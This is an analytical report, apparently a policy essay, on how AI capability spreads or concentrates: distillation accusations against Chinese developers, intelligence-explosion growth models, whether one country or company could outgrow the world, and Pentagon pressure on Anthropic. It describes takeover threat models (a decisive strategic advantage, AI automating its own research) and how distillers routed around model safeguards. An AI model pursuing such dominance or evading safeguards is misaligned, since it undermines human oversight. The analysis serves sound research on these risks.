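Developers could quickly change how widely capability spreads by changing whether they release weights. If Chinese developers stopped, people would keep the models they already had, but the open-weight lag would roughly double to six months unless a developer elsewhere had something better. This is because the best American open-weight model is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best closed model. If a leading American developer released its best weights, the lag would fall to zero that day for anyone with enough chips. Chinese developers' incentives to release weights may also weaken. A company that takes the lead has more to lose by giving its model away, and Moonshot's plan to sell shares in Hong Kong could bring in investors who want more revenue.

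### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. The student may learn how to plan a programming task, for example, but the developer doesn't get those weights, the teacher's original training data or the algorithms behind it.

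Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors who use false accounts to copy a model's abilities without permission. It also objects that the resulting models don't inherit the original's safeguards.

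Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation can improve a weak area very quickly. It is also a shortcut to more compute, because the teacher's chips produce the training data. Access to an American model is therefore partly a way round a shortage of chips. But some teachers' answers unexpectedly make a student worse. Distillation also can't replace the attempts a student must generate itself during large-scale reinforcement learning, which take most of the compute.

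A distilled model isn't always weaker than the model it was trained to copy. Lambert points out that a version of Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was for a time the company's flagship, and he believes Anthropic distilled it from the larger Opus.

### The accusations of 2026

American complaints about distillation go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they had been targeted. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

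In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). In July he alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

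The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers and counts exchanges for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
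| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of those requests contained confidential company and government data.

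China's Ministry of Commerce called the September allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese examples, according to *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (The Straits Times, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, called Anthropic's earlier accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

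The dispute is over false accounts and lack of permission. The ministry's defence of the technique does little to resolve it, because Anthropic also considers the technique legitimate in general.

### How much did distillation help?

There is now substantial evidence that large campaigns took place. Anthropic has named companies, published dates and volumes, and says it has high confidence in its attributions. But outsiders can't inspect its account records, and the company benefits if Washington restricts its competitors. The three agencies' advisory supports this evidence but may not be fully independent, since the White House had promised in April to exchange information with American developers.

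Distillation's effect on Chinese models is inferred, and EconoTimes notes that none of the published figures measures it. CyberScoop reports that the agencies took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, told DW that Kimi K3 owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

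In February Lambert judged that distillation wasn't crucial. He estimated that the exchanges then known contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, and called DeepSeek's share negligible. On the later figures, Alibaba alone would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, assuming his 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. His team used about 20 billion at a comparable stage of training its own model, Olmo 3. His point about reinforcement learning still holds, but the volume is no longer a reason to dismiss distillation.

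Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure, and that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected, so not every exchange became training data.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial press, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a student model trained on Opus 4.8's full written reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Training on the full reasoning therefore cut failures by about 30%. The comparison shows why developers hide their models' full reasoning, but it doesn't show how well the student would have done without any distillation.

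The claim about Kimi K3 and Fable 5 is less certain than the claim that Moonshot distilled Claude. Fable 5 had been available for only a few weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mainly describes requests to the older Opus models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers indirect support. Kimi K3 is strong at programming but weak at cyberattacks, as one would expect if it were distilled from a model that refuses to answer questions about attacks. However, Moonshot could also have put less effort into cyber training.

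Anthropic's account of Z.ai makes this explanation more plausible. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they were less well protected. One developer's safeguards can therefore keep an ability from spreading only if other models with the same ability are protected too.

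### Can American developers stop it?

To limit distillation, Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and sometimes asks users to prove their identity. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that distillers are getting 90% to 99% less data. The company says the filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. It has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Because distillers are paying customers, developers have a financial incentive not to block them.

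If distillation explains much of the Chinese developers' progress, models they train after October 2026 should fall further behind, particularly in programming and long tasks. The results will be hard to interpret, though, because developers can switch to distilling less protected American models, and the new limits on renting chips, which take full effect in February 2027, could affect the same Chinese models as the restrictions on distillation.

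The government has done less. The April memo proposed sharing information, helping companies coordinate and finding ways to hold foreign groups accountable, according to ASIS International. Lawfare doubted that this would worry Chinese developers. As of June, export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models.

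Lambert thinks stopping distillation will be much harder than restricting chip shipments. Answers that are useful to a customer are usually also useful for training. A developer could offer its best models only inside its own products, but it would lose the businesses that build on them.

### Theft of weights and methods

The distillation accusations against the Chinese companies concern models' outputs and reasoning, not the theft of a frontier model's weights, though officials and headlines often describe distillation as stealing. Someone who stole weights might even get a model that the developer had never released, which no distiller could reach by buying access.

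Stolen methods take longer to use than stolen weights but can improve every later model. In the earlier example, if the follower stole methods that tripled the productivity of its chips, its lag would fall from 29 months to 20. The benefit would fade as the leader made new discoveries.

Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves of frontier model weights. A state with large data centres could make much more use of stolen weights than a terrorist group could. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful theft might go unnoticed for years, unlike distillation, which leaves traces in a company's customer records.

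### Do gaps close on their own?

Some researchers argue that followers would catch up even without copying. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, base this on diminishing returns, meaning that each increase in compute improves a model less than the one before. They measure performance by loss, a model's error in predicting text, which follows

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

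where C is effective training compute. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, so developers can reduce only the rest, the avoidable error.

The paper compares a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget and benefit equally from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold.

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek model's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Difference |
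|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader eventually spends hundreds of thousands of times as much. If loss is a good guide to usefulness, outspending rivals gives only a temporary advantage.

The result depends on both developers training their models on the same kind of text with equally good algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and AI-generated data, which now matter a great deal, or for contests between models. They found that the best cheap models were catching up with the best models overall on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but the gap seemed constant or growing when they compared models by size.

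In the same table, however, the meek model's capability lag grows even as the gap in scores shrinks. Its year-three model is about 17 months behind the leader, and its year-ten model is nearly five years behind. By year ten the difference in scores is small, but the meek model has seven times as much avoidable error as the leader.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original work, develops this reply. It proves that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100%. On measures without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute C, more slowly than log log C under some mild conditions. For example, a software engineer who wants correct answers to tasks of a fixed length will eventually find cheap models good enough, while one who wants to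 delegate ever longer tasks will keep benefiting from larger models.

Fogelson and colleagues expect capability to spread in some fields and remain concentrated in others. The term "meek developer" also describes a university or a small country better than it describes Alibaba or Moonshot, because those companies' budgets are growing.

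## Whether AI that does AI research lets the leader pull away

The earlier comparisons between leaders and followers took the pace of progress as given, but that pace could change because AI models now do a growing share of AI research. A developer with better models could use them to improve its next models faster than its rivals can improve theirs, and those next models would be even better at research. If this feedback is strong enough, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could close it. The company in the lead would benefit first, and its government would gain through its authority over the company. A single AI system would come to dominate only if copies of it did most of the research.

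### From a fast takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. He expresses its speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Eventually the system may supply most of it, and from then on each improvement also increases the effort available for the next. Progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort.

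Whether one project wins depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how far apart the projects are. In past races for nuclear weapons, satellites and other strategic technologies, the runner-up usually trailed by a few months to a few years. If a takeoff lasts hours or days, Bostrom reasons, the first project will probably complete its takeoff before the second begins its own. If it lasts for decades, rivals have time to copy methods and catch up, so several projects will probably advance together. A takeoff lasting months or a few years could produce either outcome. A project that finished alone could use its superintelligence to keep others from finishing, which would turn a lead in research into a decisive strategic advantage.

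### Do the gains stay in one project?

Six years before Bostrom's book, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a similar scenario on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one project could improve its AI so quickly on its own that the rest of the world would hardly matter. He thought a few changes to a mind could have enormous effects, because human brains differ little in design from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. He also argued that an AI could rewrite the program that does the rewriting, which evolution never could.

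Hanson expected progress to be spread much more widely. He thought a capable mind consists mostly of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, more than any single team could produce. Economic growth became far faster after people took up farming, and again after the Industrial Revolution, but the first farming village and the first factory town didn't take over the world. Their neighbours traded with them and copied them.

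The leader's ability to pull away depends mainly on how much of its progress comes from its own work. Suppose a project gets 10% of its progress from its own discoveries and the rest from published research, suppliers and new staff. If AI makes the project's own research ten times as productive, its overall progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. If 90% of its progress came from its own discoveries, the same improvement would make its overall progress 9.1 times as fast.

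Events since 2008 partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Today's models are general and rest on a fairly small number of methods, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But they need huge amounts of data and compute, and several developers have stayed within months of one another, as Hanson would have predicted. Leading developers now keep more of their methods secret, though, so a larger share of each one's progress probably comes from its own work.

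### When research by AI accelerates

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones devised a model of research that makes Bostrom's ratio more precise. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, meaning how much useful research a fixed set of chips can do, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, such as the number of equally good researchers. λ (lambda) describes how well they work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, while a lower value means they partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) describes how much harder improvement becomes as software gets better. If β is 0, the same effort always raises A by the same percentage. If β is 1, it always adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of A.

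Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A doubles the research those chips can do, so R rises in proportion to A. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of A is then

(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. Software that is four times as good improves twice as fast if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, but half as fast if λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

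Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate how progress could either fizzle or accelerate, using a data centre that starts with one AI researcher producing one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six papers and then 18, the three doublings last two months, three months and four and a half months. If the next two instead take three papers and then four and a half, the three last two months, one and a half months and just over one month. If this second pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In practice the physical limits of the chips would stop it, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

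Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | about 0.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to chess, because the developers of the chess program Stockfish keep detailed records of their improvements and tests. The chess estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. For the other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement. Some of the data also measure the wrong thing for this model. The image-recognition figure, for example, tracks how efficiently developers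 can train a system rather than how efficiently they can run it.

Eth and Davidson raise the estimates to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements after training and for entirely new abilities. They then lower them to between 0.5 and 2, because past software improved while researchers were also getting more hardware. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, progress will accelerate without any extra hardware (a "software intelligence explosion"), provided people don't slow it down.

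A high r isn't enough for a large explosion. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, find that the outcome also depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start and how close software already is to its limits.

### Experiments need chips too

The model so far treats research as thinking. AI researchers also train trial models to find out which ideas work, and a million more researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, include this by splitting research effort into labour L and experimental compute K:

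R = L^(1−ε) · K^ε

Ho and Whitfill set ε at about two-thirds, roughly the share of research spending that goes on compute. Doubling the number of AI researchers while compute stays the same then raises research effort by only 26%. The condition for an explosion becomes (1 − ε) · λ/β > 1, which cuts every estimate of r to a third. The estimate for image recognition falls from 1.4 to less than 0.5. Their growth rates for OpenAI's staff, compute and software since late 2022 imply an r of about 0.96 before the correction and 0.32 after it.

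Under a stricter assumption, extra researchers can't make up for missing compute at all. Progress then depends on the number of chips, and no value of λ/β produces an explosion.

Eth and Davidson anticipated part of this criticism. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. AI systems doing the research could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. These replies work if lessons from small models hold for large ones. If useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, more efficient software may not increase their number.

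Training time may also slow an explosion. If the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, they will fit into 20 months. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but that assumes developers can keep shortening their runs without giving up too much progress.

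Chips help a developer whether or not experiments are the bottleneck, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, chips matter even more. That would favour the companies with the largest clusters, nearly all of them American, and make a small team less likely to win with one clever idea. Ho and Whitfill don't claim to have ruled out an explosion. They want researchers to test the bottleneck directly, for instance by randomly assigning teams different compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

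### How a constant lag becomes a large gap

The leader can pull away even if the follower never falls further behind in time. If capability doubles at a steady rate and the follower retraces the leader's path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the follower stays six months behind, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower when capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable when it doubles every two months. Capability here means A in the growth model, the amount of research a given set of chips can do, not a benchmark score.

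| Capability doubles every | Leader's multiple with a 3-month lag | Leader's multiple with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

A follower could remain six months behind the leader while its position became hopeless. A leader with eight times the research capacity would have a somewhat better product, and it could also try eight times as many ideas on the same number of chips.

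When progress is speeding up or slowing down, the multiple by which the leader is ahead changes over time. Suppose the leader automates its research when software takes a month to double, and a rival with the same number of chips does so three months later. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so all of them together take about 81 days. The leader would reach the limits of its chips before the rival had automated anything, a slower version of Bostrom's fast takeoff. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The leader would be about five times ahead when the rival automated its research, but only 1.7 times ahead at the end of the first year, because the rival would have had its own fast early doublings by then.

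In the second case, the leader's advantage is greatest for a few months. Even in the first case, the rival would eventually reach the same limits unless the leader used its advantage to stop the rival. Both calculations also leave out copying, which would help the rival.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Developers' own figures show that AI does a lot of their work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't make research eight times as fast, since code is only one input and more of it isn't always better. Anthropic says its AI can't yet design and develop its successor autonomously.

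Staff from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, compute and staffing. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that the pace would have risen by about 20% without it.

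Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. This is either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

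Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

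In the growth model, handing more research to AI raises R and speeds up progress whatever the value of r, so one would expect the pace to double at the start of either a fizzle or an explosion. Only continued acceleration after AI has taken over most of the work would distinguish the two. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against an early fizzle.

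The results also cover only one company. If OpenAI and Google are speeding up by as much, all three companies could stay level while the followers fall behind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents speeding up its research too, although the agents perform unevenly.

Models are much weaker at inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The published technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains in performance, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. These results are early and involve only one human invention, but they suggest that AI speeds up research mainly by carrying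 out and refining ideas, while people still supply many of the important ones.

### What TasteVal measures

Even if experiments are the bottleneck, AI can speed up research by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability, which they call experimental research taste, on eight tasks such as selecting training data and making models resistant to hostile prompts. They wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that developers can't train on them.

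In each test, the model acts as the Researcher and describes an experiment in words. A Coder agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results, which the Researcher uses to design the next experiment. The Researcher can't write experiment code, so being good at programming doesn't give it an advantage. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours in total.

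Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to play the Researcher under the same conditions. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main score, a compute multiplier, is the compute the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the compute the model needed. If the best expert's final result takes 40 hours of chip time and a model matches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

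Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of 20 models at 2.3, equivalent to matching a 40-hour result in about 17 hours. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best of a few experts on each task, but perhaps only slightly. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

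This bears directly on Ho and Whitfill's objection. A multiplier of 2 has the same effect as running the experiments on chips twice as fast, so K could in effect keep growing even if the data centre added no chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that improving taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, though they call this substitution naive.

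The same paper found no acceleration when it ignored compute and compared final scores. On that measure, the models' performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models are reaching the experts' results much sooner, but what they achieve with the whole budget has improved at the same rate as before. The final score may matter more for a leader trying to make discoveries that nobody else can.

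The tasks are also easier than frontier research in important ways. They have clear scores and quick feedback, run on one chip instead of thousands, and start with a problem someone else has chosen. Skill at choosing problems is hard to measure. When Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, it estimated that human researchers agree with the preferred answers only 77% of the time.

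### The models that outsiders can't test

Measured lags compare release dates, but a developer can use a model for its own research before releasing it. The lag between the models that developers actually have is

true lag = measured lag + time the leader holds its model back − time the follower holds its model back

If the measured lag between releases is three months, and the leader waits four months before release while the follower waits one, the true lag is six months. If capability doubles every two months, the leader's advantage is eightfold instead of less than threefold. The true lag can also be shorter than the measured one, when a follower spends longer testing a model than the leader did.

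Developers hold models back because the models need safety testing, are expensive to run, or are too dangerous to sell. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for the last reason. AI that does research gives developers another reason, because a model that speeds up its owner's work may be worth more inside the company than on the market, where rivals could use it for their own research or distil it. But a company that sells nothing new for months loses revenue it needs for chips, and may lose customers to competitors. A leader with several close rivals therefore can't easily keep its best models to itself for long.

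Rivals and governments can't check the basis of the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and METR itself didn't have unrestricted access to the company's unreleased models. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster, which would be a sensible precaution if know-how spreads as easily as Hanson thought.

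A company's public statements can lag behind its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and "not yet two" is small, but it matters because a government might wait for such a threshold before acting, and at a doubling time of two or three months, a reporting delay uses up much of the time available.

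### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Better software doesn't by itself produce chips, power stations or weapons. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers a peaceful route from a lead in AI to a decisive strategic advantage, in which one economy becomes far larger than all the others. Davidson describes the argument as speculative.

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage, their relative sizes never change. Davidson suggests that advanced AI could make growth accelerate, because a country whose machines do both mental and physical work can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. He represents this with

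Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. The larger economy grows faster. If a country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world with 40%, and k is chosen so that the country's output would become infinite after ten years, its share rises to 67% after five years, 86% after nine and 98% shortly before ten. Output can't become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

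Trade is the first difficulty. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull ahead without trading with them. Davidson thinks this is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

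No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, America would have to rediscover how to build the best lithography machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, but thinks a leader could accept this for a short time or separate from the others gradually. That depends on very fast growth afterwards, and the sacrifice would be much less attractive if rebuilding a supply chain took ten years.

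Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that the leading country could outgrow the rest. Followers can buy a robot and take it apart instead of making the discoveries themselves. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. German workers might use an AI made in California to build better robots, and Germany would then have the robots and the factories to make more. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make American companies and citizens richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's chip controls against authoritarian states.

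One reader replied to a forum copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that leaks would fall sharply once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader thought that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if others didn't attack it or impose a severe trade embargo. The argument about leaks is a good one for research secrets, but it hardly applies to products, which the leader has to sell or use where others can examine them.

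Members of a winning bloc might also fear being left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together. A single country wouldn't face the problem in the same form because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while ahead would keep its advantage after others caught up technologically. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space.

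### Factories, armed forces and time

All of this takes longer than a lead in software is likely to last. Davidson estimates that physical capital, such as factories and machines, would double about once a year after the arrival of AI that can do nearly all human work. At that rate, a seven-month lead would give the leader about 50% more capital, which is useful but far from enough for dominance. Energy capacity may grow more slowly, because a better design doesn't shorten a new power plant's wait for a grid connection. To dominate, a leader would have to keep its rivals behind for years or double its physical capital much faster than Davidson expects.

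The essay deliberately leaves out military force, which is a serious gap in the argument. A nuclear-armed country that saw its share of the world economy collapsing could threaten war while it still had the means. Even with ten times the output, the leader would need a way to defend against existing warheads or disable them, and either would probably require building, testing and deploying new equipment in large numbers. Cyberattacks need fewer factories, so they are a faster way to turn better software into power, but shutting down a rival's computers would not be enough to let the leader govern the country.

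Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world, and calls it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by being the first to automate its research and then buying most of the world's compute. It would then need more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion. Davidson later became more optimistic about how fast capital could grow, because he thought a software explosion would come first and produce much better AI to design the machines. The company would also need its government to leave it alone throughout, but the government would have strong security reasons to take control, since factories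 on that scale could make weapons.

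## How defence and intelligence agencies favour, restrict and use developers

A government can influence which AI developers get ahead without taking any of them over. Defence and intelligence agencies buy AI models, test them, brief the companies that make them and protect those companies from foreign spies. Some agencies also build their own AI systems. These activities affect the number of capable developers differently, but nearly all of them strengthen a state's hold over the developers in its territory. The evidence concerns companies and states, so it has little bearing on whether one AI system will outgrow the rest. Most of the evidence is American, because Chinese agencies disclose much less about their dealings with companies.

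### What the Pentagon's money is worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is very little for a frontier developer. Anthropic raised 150 times as much in one funding round seven months later. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market with room for five developers, adding the full $800 million to one year's revenue would make room for 5.02.

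As a customer, the Pentagon does almost nothing to fund additional frontier developers. Its contracts matter more to companies that already have one, because classified work requires staff with security clearances and specially approved data centres, and a company that has both can compete for the next contract more easily than a newcomer. The Pentagon can also do a company far more harm by turning against it than good by buying from it, as Anthropic found in 2026.

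### Anthropic's refusal

In 2024 the Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, started using Claude in military operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

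Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

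According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

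The ban on contractors was the most dangerous of these measures because it threatened Anthropic's access to chips, which a frontier developer cannot survive without, though it can survive the loss of military customers. Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and supply its computing, share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Microsoft and Oracle. If the Pentagon had applied the ban literally, Amazon and Google would have had to choose between Anthropic and the US military.

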